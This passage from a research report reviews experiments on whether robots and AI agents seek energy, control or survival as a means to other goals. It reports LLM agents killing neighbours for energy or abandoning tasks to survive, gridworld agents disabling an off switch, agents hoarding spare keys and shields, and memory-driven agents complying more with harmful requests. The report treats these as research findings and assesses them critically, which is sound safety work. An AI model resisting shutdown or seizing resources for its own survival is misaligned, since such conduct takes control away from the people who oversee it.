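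After 1,000 generations, almost every robot went for an energy source if it could see nothing else of interest. When both an energy source and another robot's tail-light were visible, "foragers" always took the energy, while "trackers" with enough charge waited for the other robot to turn round. In the population that Elfwing and Doya examined most closely, foragers spent about 78 per cent of their lives foraging and trackers about 58 per cent.

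The extra foraging brought little benefit. Foragers averaged an energy level of 0.81 when they mated, against 0.77 for trackers. But a population made up only of foragers produced about 16 offspring per robot, compared with about 20 for one made up only of trackers. Foragers did well only when they were rare, because they relied on trackers to do the waiting, and the mix was stable at about a quarter foragers. All the robots needed energy, but those that put gathering it above everything else were usually worse off as a result.

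### Nothing scored at all

Floreano and Mondada suggested repeating their experiment without a fitness formula, copying the individuals that lived longest. Researchers have since done something similar with embodied evolution, in which robots exchange genes as they operate, with no central program to select them. In *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues introduced mEDEA, an algorithm that does not score the robots. A robot spreads its genes by passing them to other robots it meets.

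*An investigation of environmental influence on the benefits of adaptation mechanisms* describes a test of mEDEA that switched between two phases. In one, movement required no energy, so a robot only had to meet another to spread its genes. In the other, it had to harvest energy before it could move. The population adapted efficiently to the changes. The setup is close to the ideal test of whether robots harvest energy as a means to spreading their genes, because the value of energy changes while the way genes spread stays the same. The most important measurement is whether harvesting declined in the phase where movement required no energy, and how quickly.

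Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2018) conclude in their review, *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, that pressure from the environment alone can produce robots that sustain themselves. They cite work in which changing the supply and value of energy led to a range of behaviours. They also warn that a task may conflict with survival, for example by requiring robots to take risks or use up resources they need to survive.

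| Experiment | Did anyone reward or score energy directly? | What spread a robot's genes |
|---|---|---|
| Floreano and Mondada | No | Speed away from walls, summed over a life |
| Uchibe and Doya | Yes, as a reward | Exchanges with other robots |
| Elfwing, batteries as fitness | Yes, as the fitness score | Batteries captured |
| Elfwing and Doya | Yes for learning to forage, no for choosing when | Matings, with better odds at high energy |
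| Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues | No | Meetings with other robots |

The two experiments where the answer is "no" are good evidence that selection can produce energy-seeking as a means to an end. In mEDEA, however, success depends almost entirely on staying active long enough to meet others, so energy-seeking there shows what robots need to persist but is little evidence about other goals. Floreano and Mondada's robots did have a separate goal, which was to move fast in open space. Testing whether different goals lead to energy-seeking would require evolving robots in the same arena for several unrelated tasks, such as pushing blocks or staying near a sound, and counting how many of those tasks led robots to use the charger.

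### A reward for bodily balance

Homeostatic reinforcement learning builds the need for energy into the reward. The designer chooses a healthy level for each bodily quantity, such as charge or temperature, and measures the body's distance d from those levels. The reward for a step is the amount by which this distance falls:

r = d(now) − d(next)

If the healthy level is a full battery, charging from 40 per cent to full earns 0.6, and docking with a full battery earns nothing. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

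return = d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

The agent can't change d₀, its distance at the start, so it does best by keeping all the later distances small.

Among the four reasons for being at the charger, this is direct reward. It is easy to mistake for charging as a means to another goal, because a robot with a homeostatic reward stops seeking the charger when its battery is full, as Floreano and Mondada's robot did. Observing that a robot keeps its battery full therefore doesn't show which reason applies. A better test is to let the gauge fall as usual but make an empty battery harmless. A robot that charged in order to move should stop charging, while one with a homeostatic reward should continue.

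A reward for balance is also not a reward for survival. If the robot starts with a full battery, d₀ is 0, and the formula shows that its return can never be above 0. Any trip away from the charger makes the return negative. For example, if the robot alternates between one step away, for a reward of −0.1, and one step back, its return with γ at 0.9 is about −0.05. Sitting on the charger forever gives a return of 0, and so does being switched off, if the battery then stops draining. With no other reward, the robot would have no reason to prefer staying on the charger to being switched off.

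Such a robot could still show instrumental behaviour, but we would have to look for it in behaviour the reward doesn't cover. If it carried spare battery packs to distant rooms, or kept other robots away from the charger, it would be gathering resources as a means to balance. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) let the reward for food itself evolve.

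### Language models that have to eat

Language models can forage in a simulated world without being trained in it. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a 30-by-30 grid based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents competing for a resource. An agent used 2 units of energy when it moved and 1 when it stayed put, and it gained 50 when it stepped onto an energy source. Depending on the experiment, it could also reproduce using 150 units, share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

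The prompt contained no stated goal, but its wording was not neutral. If an agent's energy dropped below zero, the stated result was "you die and are removed from the world", and one of the listed options was to "attack and kill other agents". An agent's status report listed its descendants and gave its age as "steps survived", and agents were asked for their "thoughts and feelings" before each action.

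When energy was plentiful, the models gathered it readily. GPT-4.1, when alone, acquired nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps, although moving at every step would have used only 400. The agent didn't know how long the run would last, and collecting energy was the only obvious form of success, which may explain what looks like hoarding. In a more crowded version, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. When GPT-4o-mini agents could reproduce, most did so soon after they had enough energy, though a sizeable minority built up much more first.

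To test scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. They repeated this with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added to the prompt. In a separate experiment, they told agents to fetch a treasure to the north within 20 steps. The route was either safe or crossed a poison zone, and they warned agents in the prompt that stepping on the poison would soon kill them.

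| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" prompt | Kept to task, safe route | Kept to task, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
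| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

The data give only weak support to Masumori and Ikegami's conclusion that some models have "genuine survival instincts". Every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which is consistent with six runs per condition, as are the reported spreads. With six runs, GPT-4o's drop from 83 to 17 per cent would be a drop from five attacks to one, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

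The models also rank differently in the two experiments. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half the runs, yet always walked into the poison. GPT-4.1-mini never attacked, but gave up the dangerous task in two out of three runs. Claude 3.5 Haiku also often gave up the dangerous task, but shared its energy in 83 per cent of runs in the scarcity test. A single survival drive that was stronger in some models than in others would not produce this pattern.

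### Usefulness or imitation

Neither experiment shows survival as a means to another goal. In the scarcity test, the agents had no other goal. An agent with 20 units of energy could stand still for about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour roughly doubled that, but it could only use the extra steps to search for energy when none was available.

The treasure test did have a goal, so giving up is evidence against the idea that the models sought survival as a means to that goal. With the deadline approaching and no other way across the poison, an agent that wanted only the treasure would gain nothing by staying alive on the wrong side, so it should have tried to cross, however poor its chances. Those chances do seem to have been poor. Even the models that always kept to the task advanced only about 7 squares on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, so they probably died on the way.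 A model that turned back may have put its survival above the task, or it may have interpreted the warning as a sign that whoever wrote the prompt didn't really want it to go.

The models can't have learned any of this by trial and error in the grid, because nothing updated their networks and each agent's memory went back only three steps. Masumori and Ikegami argue that models absorb reasoning about survival as they learn to predict human writing, which is full of it. One sample response supports this explanation. An agent with 343 units and energy sources nearby chose to stay where it was and said it would coordinate gathering "to optimize colony sustainability". The word "colony" doesn't appear in the experimenters' own wording, but the agent had used it in a note to itself one step earlier.

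A third possibility is that the models attacked because they inferred from the rules that they needed energy to survive. Some wrote this before attacking. One described taking its neighbour's energy as possibly "the only way to survive", then apologised to its victim. But a model imitating human stories about desperate people would write the same thing. The "game" sentence is better evidence because it did not change the value of energy. If GPT-4o attacked only because energy was useful, that sentence should have made no difference. With so few runs, though, this evidence is only suggestive.

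Changing the wording would separate these explanations better. In preliminary runs, Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" with milder phrases and saw similar behaviour, but the agents still had energy and could die. An experimenter could call energy "blue points", describe death as removal from a list, and reverse the rule in half the runs, so that collecting too many points removed an agent. Models that reason about usefulness should avoid the points in the reversed runs. Models that only imitate stories of hunger and danger should mostly ignore the points under either rule. Training a network from scratch in the same grid, without human text, would show how much of the gathering and killing comes from the energy rules alone.

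## How a useful means can become a lasting goal

Floreano and Mondada's evolved robot left the charger almost as soon as it arrived, so it gave no sign of valuing charging for its own sake. But its network couldn't change during its lifetime. A robot that learns from reward comes to value whatever leads to reward, which may include the charger. It can keep valuing something after it stops being useful, and how long this lasts depends on how the robot stores and updates that value.

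### Value passed back to the charger

Many learning algorithms keep an estimate, V, of the future reward an agent can expect from each state. Temporal-difference learning corrects the estimate after every step, using the estimate for the state the agent has just reached:

new V(here) = (1 − α) × old V(here) + α × [ r + γ × V(next) ]

Here r is the reward for the step, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales each correction.

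Suppose the mapping robot repeats a trip of four steps. It leaves the charger, crosses a corridor, goes through a doorway and maps a room, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the trip. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 1, and let every estimate start at 0. The first trip raises the room's value to 1. On the second trip the doorway gets a value of 0.9, because it leads to the room. The corridor gets 0.81 on the third trip, and the charger gets 0.9³, or about 0.73, on the fourth. The charger has never earned the robot any reward, but it gains value because it is three steps from the room.

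Now suppose the engineers stop rewarding the robot for the room, but it keeps making the trip. With α at 0.5, the estimates change as follows:

| Trips since the reward stopped | Room | Doorway | Corridor | Charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

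A drop in value spreads back along the route as slowly as the earlier gain did. The charger keeps its full value for three trips and has lost half of it after seven, when the room is worth almost nothing. With α at 0.01, losing half would take about 370 trips.

The decline can also stop early. Suppose the robot has another errand worth 0.3 and always chooses the option with the higher value. It stops going to the charger after the eighth trip, when the charger's value has fallen to 0.26. Without more trips to correct it, that value stays at 0.26, so the robot will return to the charger if the other errand disappears.

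Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, compare such estimates to secondary reinforcers, psychologists' term for things an animal learns to find rewarding because they predict food or some other primary reward. A secondary reinforcer loses its power unless the primary reward keeps following it, much as the charger does in the table. Temporal-difference learning alone should therefore give a continual learner habits that last for a while after they stop being useful, but not permanent goals.

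A high estimate also doesn't guarantee that the agent will seek the state. Many algorithms train a policy, called the actor, using a separate value estimate, called the critic. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found that the actor's behavior didn't match the critic's estimates in CoinRun. The critic gave its highest values near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not the coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. An engineer who finds that a robot's critic gives a high value to being at the charger still has to check whether the robot goes there.

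### Skills and temporary bonuses

An agent can also keep a useful means as a skill, a stored policy for reaching a subgoal, which it can use like a single action. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004) reported initial results on agents that build hierarchies of such skills, in an earlier paper also called *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. An agent could keep a docking skill long after the task that first required it, just as Groth and colleagues' stored policies helped a new agent learn to lift a cube. But an agent that chooses skills by their value for the current task has no reason to dock when it doesn't need to charge, so keeping the skill doesn't make docking a goal.

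Engineers sometimes speed up learning with shaping rewards, extra rewards designed to leave the best policies unchanged. Singh and colleagues cite a proof that adding them is equivalent to starting the agent with different value estimates, which experience gradually corrects. A docking bonus designed this way would lose its influence as the robot learned, unlike an ordinary bonus.

### Rewards chosen by their results

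Evolution can make a means permanently rewarding, and Singh and colleagues built a simple version of this process. They gave simulated agents different reward functions, let each agent learn for a lifetime, and scored the lifetime on a separate measure called fitness. The best reward function is

r\* = the r that maximises E[ F(lifetime of an agent that learns from r) ]

where F is fitness and E is the average over many environments. The agent tries to maximise r and never sees F.

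In their first experiment, fitness was the amount of food an agent ate in a 6-by-6 grid with two boxes. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped one step after the agent opened the box, so the agent had to eat it at once. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. The researchers compared 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and whether each box was open.

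When food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps, the best reward function gave a reward of 0.7 or 0.3 for eating, depending on the state of the boxes. It also gave 0.1 or 0.2 when a hungry agent had just opened a box, and a small negative reward in every other hungry state. Opening a box did not feed the agent, but it was a necessary step towards food in every environment, so the search selected a reward function that rewarded opening boxes in itself.

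Another version lasted 20,000 steps, with no food in the boxes for the first 10,000. The best reward function again favoured opening boxes, by making hunger less unpleasant when a box was open. Its agents opened and reopened the empty boxes throughout that time, and were ready to eat when the food arrived. They could not have learned to value the boxes from food, because there had not been any yet. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more often, but neglected to eat.

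The second experiment put a bird-like agent in a 3-by-3 grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. The agent couldn't see the worm until it reached it, and after each meal a new worm appeared in one of the other corridors. The best reward function was

r = 0.147 × (1 after eating, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. Over 10,000 steps, agents with this reward ate about 409 worms on average. Agents that moved at random ate about 61, and agents rewarded only for eating ate about 1. The last group planned with a model that wrongly predicted food where they had found it before, so they usually got stuck.

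This reverses the usual question of whether curiosity leads agents to seek resources. The researchers wanted agents that found food, and their search for a suitable reward made curiosity permanently rewarding because it helped the agents find food. An agent with this reward would keep exploring even if the worms it eats ran out.

The result is limited as a model of resource-seeking because the researchers chose which features the search could reward and the agents had no way to hoard food. Singh and colleagues also argue that rewards for intermediate steps compensate for an agent's weaknesses, such as a short life or poor information. They quote an analysis by Samuelson and Swinkels, which found that an agent that perfectly understood its world would do best by valuing only the number of its descendants. If so, more capable learners should need fewer built-in rewards for intermediate steps.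 But engineers can now search for such rewards more efficiently than Singh and colleagues did. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) describes later methods that adjust intrinsic rewards gradually during training.

### More keys than chests

Training can also leave an agent seeking a means that was never itself rewarded. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and locked chests. Each key opened one chest, and the agent earned reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. After 200 million training steps, the researchers put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

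The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Its reward was much lower than in training. Langosco and colleagues classify the keys as an instrumental goal that the agent had learned to pursue. They suggest it may have learned this goal partly because, in training, it collected keys more often than it opened chests, and collecting keys was still correlated with reward. They don't report how many surplus keys it collected.

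Of the experiments on goal misgeneralization, this one comes closest to hoarding. But it doesn't show whether the agent had acquired a lasting goal, because the researchers stopped its learning before they changed the mazes. If it had kept learning, the agent might have lost interest in spare keys after a few thousand more episodes. Its incentive to do so could have been weak, though, because with γ at 0.999, a detour of 50 steps reduced the value of a later chest by only about 5 per cent.

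In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt the task so that most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. They added mazes like the test ones to the training, in proportions from 0.001 to 10 per cent. With standard training, agents continued to overvalue keys until about 10 per cent of the training mazes had spare keys. By comparison, Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the CoinRun agent by placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of levels.

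A few counterexamples in training may not be enough to correct a wrong goal, because they may barely change the average reward. Suppose that 1 maze in 100 has spare keys and that a key-collector loses half the possible reward there. Its average loss over all mazes is only 0.5 per cent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy can pursue the wrong goal and still be nearly optimal in training if the cases that expose the wrong goal are rare enough.

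The proposed remedy is to train more often on mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. This usually helped, but in the key mazes one variant did worse than standard training. That variant used the highest score any agent had achieved in a maze as its estimate of the best possible result, but agents rarely scored well by chance where chests were scarce. A version that calculated the true maximum avoided the problem at every non-zero proportion tested.

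Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found a similar case in which agents kept collecting a means of protection they no longer needed. The agents received a reward of 1 for each apple they collected and lost 1 whenever a monster caught them. They could also collect shields, which earned no reward but destroyed a monster on contact. Agents trained in episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them. In tests lasting 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields and so gathered fewer apples. Agents trained in episodes of 100 or 200 steps had also experienced periods with no monsters left. Once they had destroyed the monsters, they collected shields at about the same rate as an agent acting at random.

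### The agent that felled its forest

Shah and colleagues also studied an agent that never stopped learning. It lived in a 10-by-10 grid with up to 10 trees and earned 1 for each tree it chopped down. There were no episodes and no resets. When n trees were standing and there was room for another, the chance that a new tree would appear at each step was

max[ 0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11) ]

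The chance is about 29 per cent with nine trees standing, about 9 per cent with one, and one in a million with none. An agent that wants to chop as many trees as possible over a long life should therefore leave some standing.

At first the agent moved randomly and rarely chopped anything, so the forest stayed full. Each improvement at chopping brought more reward, until the agent could cut down the last tree. It did so in most copies of the world, and its reward then stayed near zero for a long time.

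Further learning eventually corrected this. The agent first learned to stop chopping when only one to three trees remained, and the forest recovered. By the end, it chopped readily when there were seven or more trees and rarely when there were fewer. Runs with other random seeds showed the same pattern. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent still felled every tree and never recovered.

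The agent earned reward directly for every tree it felled, so chopping was never just a means. It later learned to leave trees standing, which earned no reward itself but let more trees grow back. A continual learner might come to protect a resource as a means in this way. Before the agent had experienced the collapse, it showed no tendency to protect the forest on which all its future reward depended.

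The experiment also gave the agent more chances to learn than a single life would, because it learned from 256 copies of the world at once. A new tree would take a million steps on average to appear in one bare world, but across 256 bare worlds one would appear about every 3,900 steps, and the shared policy could learn from each. A lone robot that exhausted its energy supply would have to wait much longer for another chance, if it survived at all.

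### Simple systems and large ones

Thorstad objects that many examples of goal misgeneralization, including the key and tree experiments, depend on very simple systems. On this view, misgeneralization becomes rarer as systems grow more capable and learn from a wider range of situations. Any current language model can explain why an agent shouldn't collect keys and ignore chests. When Thorstad proposed that strategy to GPT-4o, it rejected it as counterproductive. Thorstad doesn't mention that the agent in the tree experiment recovered, which would have strengthened the objection.

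The objection is weaker for robots that learn from scratch. A small network that learns by trial and error is the kind of system this report covers, so its simplicity is no reason to set the evidence aside. The objection is stronger against predictions about advanced AI, which Thorstad criticizes.

In one of Shah and colleagues' tests, even a large language model made the error. The researchers gave Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, ten examples in which a computer asked for the values of two unknown variables so that it could work out a sum. When they then gave Gopher sums with no unknowns, it still asked a question first, such as what the value of 6 was. Gopher is now an old model, and it was following a pattern in its prompt without any further training, so the result is weak evidence of what current systems would do.

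More recent models give mixed evidence. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and measured goal drift, or how far an agent departs from its assigned goal. When a model had invested its whole budget, its drift score was the share of the money in the wrong stocks. Messages in the simulation pressed the models to reduce emissions instead of maximising profit. Apart from minor fluctuations, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed on its assigned goal for 30 steps, as Thorstad would expect.

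In another of their tests, the prompt told models to minimise emissions as an instrumental goal until the fund passed a threshold, and then to maximise profit. The newer models consistently identified when to switch, and most then had low drift scores. The main exceptions were Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The models did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had failed to switch properly. In the longer version of the test, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten steps. Most of the other models correctly identified the new goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but didn't sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. So a model's ability to explain the right goal is weaker evidence about its behaviour than Thorstad suggests.

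This drift fell far short of a lasting attachment to green stocks. The models may not have sold them because the inherited record showed no sales. Their performance also varied from run to run. When Menon and colleagues repeated some of the tests in a simulated emergency room, they found that the effect of an inherited record depended heavily on the setting. The evidence does not undermine Thorstad's larger point that no known example of misgeneralization comes close to an attempt to disempower humanity.

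### Agents that learn from their own records

Some language-model agents improve by saving notes on past tasks and consulting them later, while the model itself stays fixed. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models set up this way in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. The agents first gathered experience from harmless tasks on simulated websites or in simulated homes. The researchers then gave them harmful requests and measured how often the agents complied.

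All seven models complied with more of the harmful requests in all three sets. On one set of web tasks, GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 37 to 50 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17 to 23 per cent. On household tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from about 21 to 29 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from about 30 to 39 per cent. When agents kept adding notes as they worked, compliance increased early and then stayed high. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety declined further and did not recover on its own.

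The notes themselves seem to have caused the change. In the version with continuing updates, GPT-4o complied with 51 per cent of harmful web requests when it had its notes. When the researchers replaced the notes with an equally long expansion of its instructions, it complied with 38 per cent, close to the original 37. The notes described how to complete tasks but not when to refuse, and retrieving more of them made the agents less safe. Adding records of refusals reduced harmful compliance but also led the agents to refuse harmless requests.

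The agents' habit of completing tasks had spread to situations where completing them was wrong. This resembles a means that persists after its purpose is gone, but the mechanism differs from the one that raised the charger's value. The models never changed, so deleting the notes would immediately remove the notes' influence. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure whether the agents gathered money, energy, access or anything else they could use later.

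In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) did measure resource-seeking, but in a much simpler system. A tiny controller program with 20 adjustable numbers moved a simulated microbe around a dish. Each controller had a limited lifetime, which ran down 20 times more slowly near food. When it expired, a slightly altered copy of a randomly chosen surviving controller took over the same body. No controller received a reward or an instruction to approach food, although a separate, weak guidance command pushed the body towards an often outdated estimate of the food's location.

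In the version that made local sensing useful, the share of time spent near food rose from 3.4 per cent to between 68 and 86 per cent. In an easier world, the controllers pushed constantly backwards instead of learning to use their sensors. This unintended trick fixed the body's heading and, combined with the guidance, held the body just inside the feeding area. Shkolnikov also reversed the left and right food sensors halfway through some runs. A controller that could no longer change then steered away from food, while a population that could still change acquired a new way to reach it.

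| Study | What experience changed | What the researchers measured | Resource-seeking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Notes that the model consulted | Compliance with harmful requests | Not measured |
| Menon and colleagues | The record of earlier decisions | Money in the wrong stocks | Not measured |
| Shkolnikov | Which controllers survived | Time spent near food | Measured, and selected almost directly |

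Shkolnikov's result is closer to the evolution of foraging robots than to learning within one lifetime. Controllers that stayed near food left more copies, so selection favoured food-seeking almost directly. Reversing the sensors changed how to reach food but not the benefit of reaching it. The population replaced its old way of reaching food and kept the drive to seek it, which was still useful.

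### Forgetting, and being unable to forget

In a table of values, each entry changes only when the agent visits that state. A neural network stores many values in the same weights, so learning about one place can change the value of another. Suppose a network calculates the charger's value as a + b and a photocopier's as b + c, where b stands for features the two machines share. Let a and b each be 0.365 and c be 0. If the robot learns that the photocopier is worthless, training splits the correction equally between b and c. The charger's value then drops from 0.73 to 0.55, even though the robot hasn't been near it.

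Enough changes like this can erase a skill or a drive completely, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Groth and colleagues' curious arm lost its earlier skills in a similar way. Forgetting removes useful habits as well as useless ones, so a robot could stop seeking its charger while it still needed to charge.

Continually learning systems often store past experience and keep training on it to avoid forgetting, but this can preserve an outdated drive. Suppose half the trips in the mapping robot's store date from when the room still earned a reward of 1. If the robot trains equally on all of them, its estimate for the room settles near 0.5 and its estimate for the charger near 0.36. Both estimates stay there as long as the mixture of old and new trips stays the same, even if the robot keeps finding that the reward is gone.

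Long training can also cause loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn. A robot that loses plasticity before it has learned to use its charger may never acquire the habit. If the loss comes later, the robot may be unable to drop the habit. In the four-step example, lowering the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.01 had this effect, and the charger took about 370 trips to lose half its value instead of 7.

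If a robot still visits a useless charger after a year, the visits may have become a lasting goal, or its network may have almost stopped learning. Teaching the robot an unrelated task would help to distinguish these explanations. If it learns the new task quickly and still goes to the charger, loss of plasticity is probably not the reason.

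## Penalising gains in control, or rewarding human control

A drive can be slow to fade after it stops being useful, so it may be easier to prevent an agent from acquiring one. Engineers can try this by changing the reward, and their results are also evidence about instrumental convergence. If a small penalty stops an agent from seeking control, the tendency depends on how people design the reward. If the only penalty that works stops the agent from doing anything at all, either the tendency is strong or the penalty targets the wrong behaviour.

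A user could use a sentence to redirect a curious robot arm from one coloured cube to another, but it would probably be harder to turn an agent away from something that helps with almost every goal.

### A price for changing what the agent can do

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced a method called attainable utility preservation. The agent has its ordinary task and a set of auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue. It pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue those goals, compared with doing nothing:

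reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could get on auxiliary goal i after taking that action, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Like formal power, the penalty depends on what the agent could achieve under many goals.

Suppose someone is about to switch a robot off, and it has one step left in which to disable the switch. Its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it is on. With γ at 0.9, disabling the switch makes that goal worth 10, and doing nothing makes it worth 1. The change is 9 times the value of doing nothing, so with λ at 0.67 the penalty for disabling the switch is about 6. If staying on would only let the robot map one more room, for a reward of 1, it scores higher by accepting shutdown.

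This works only if the penalty covers gains. Staying switched on makes the robot better able to pursue its auxiliary goal, so a penalty for losses alone would be zero.

### Five grids and a game

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds, in episodes of at most 20 steps. The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing its task, and the researchers checked whether it also caused a side effect specific to that grid. In three grids, the side effects were wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person and disabling an off switch. In the other two, they were putting a vase back on a conveyor belt after rescuing it and stopping a pallet that the agent should have left alone. The auxiliary goals were 30 random reward functions.

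| Agent | Tests passed | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2 of 5 | Crate, person, off switch |
| Full method, with a nine-step comparison | 5 of 5 | None |
| One-step comparison, no model of the world | 4 of 5 | Off switch |
| Compared with the starting state | 3 of 5 | Off switch, pallet |
| Compared with never having acted | 4 of 5 | Vase |
| Penalty for losses only | 4 of 5 | Off switch |

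The off-switch grid is the most relevant to instrumental convergence. The agent could reach its goal only by disabling the switch, and disabling it earned no reward in itself. The unpenalised agent disabled the switch, while the agent with the full method let the episode end. A designer can therefore remove shutdown avoidance, at least from an agent that plans with a perfect model of a tiny world.

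The method's success also supports part of the convergence hypothesis. In the crate grid, five random auxiliary goals were enough to protect the crate. If different goals had depended on different things, Turner and colleagues would have expected to need an enormous number of them. So the method seems to work because many goals benefit from the same options, which is Thorstad's Goal Realization claim on a small scale.

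The next test used SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game as a benchmark, said that such penalties needed more research before they could handle large, changing worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then applied the method to four SafeLife tasks. Agents earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells, and the researchers measured how much the agents disturbed green cells, which the reward ignored.

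The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. A network learned to summarise the resulting images as a single number, and making that number large became the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue this goal. The researchers then froze what it had learned and trained a new policy on the task with the penalty. They compared it with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

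| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The penalty therefore reduced damage with little loss of performance in most of these tasks. When Turner and colleagues made the penalty much stronger, the agent stopped moving entirely. SafeLife is weaker evidence about control-seeking than the off-switch grid, because disturbing green cells doesn't necessarily give an agent more control.

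### Later penalties

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) combined a similar penalty with a reward for empathy. Their agent crossed a grid containing breakable vats, sometimes with a person trapped inside one. When nobody needed rescuing, the penalty raised the share of vats left intact from about 4 to 99.5 per cent. When a person was trapped in a vat on the agent's route, the penalty alone made the agent passive. It left almost every vat intact and rescued the person only 0.3 per cent of the time. Adding the empathy reward raised the rescue rate to 99.8 per cent.

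*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) penalises the power that one agent in a team holds over another. It warns against applying the penalty only at the start, because the other agents would then have no reason to keep limiting an agent's power after it misbehaves.

Turner introduced the original method to reduce an agent's impact, and wrote in 2022 that the dissertation offered no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking.

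### Where the penalty fails

The penalty depends on the comparison used to measure change. If the agent compares the present with the starting state, it has an incentive to prevent changes that would have happened anyway, which is why one version stopped the pallet. If it compares the present with a world in which it never acted, the rescued vase counts as a lasting change, so that version collected its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems.

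But some robots can't safely do nothing. A two-legged robot falls over if its motors stop, so every step it takes to stay upright would count as a gain in ability.

Comparing one step at a time also misses gains that the agent could make later. If the robot has two steps' warning before shutdown instead of one, it can do nothing now and still disable the switch at the next step. Its auxiliary goal is therefore worth 10 whether it acts now or waits, so it can disable the switch immediately without penalty. Turner and colleagues corrected this in the grid by comparing what would happen if the agent did nothing for several more steps.

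That correction doesn't stop an agent from gradually collecting things that are always available. Suppose the robot needs a key for its auxiliary goal, and the key is three steps away. Each step towards the key lets the robot reach it one step sooner than standing still would. With γ at 0.996, the value used in the gridworlds, and λ at 0.67, the total penalty for the trip is less than 0.01. The penalty would be large only if the key were about to disappear.

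The penalty has an odd effect on charging for the same reason. Suppose the mapping robot has two steps of charge left, the charger is two steps away, and standing still also drains the battery. Its auxiliary goal is again to stay on, and γ is 0.9. Going to the charger now incurs about 8.3 in penalties, far more than the 3.4 that charging would add to its mapping reward. With three steps of charge left, it could make the same trip without a penalty. A penalised robot would therefore do best to charge early, which might look to an observer like a stronger interest in energy.

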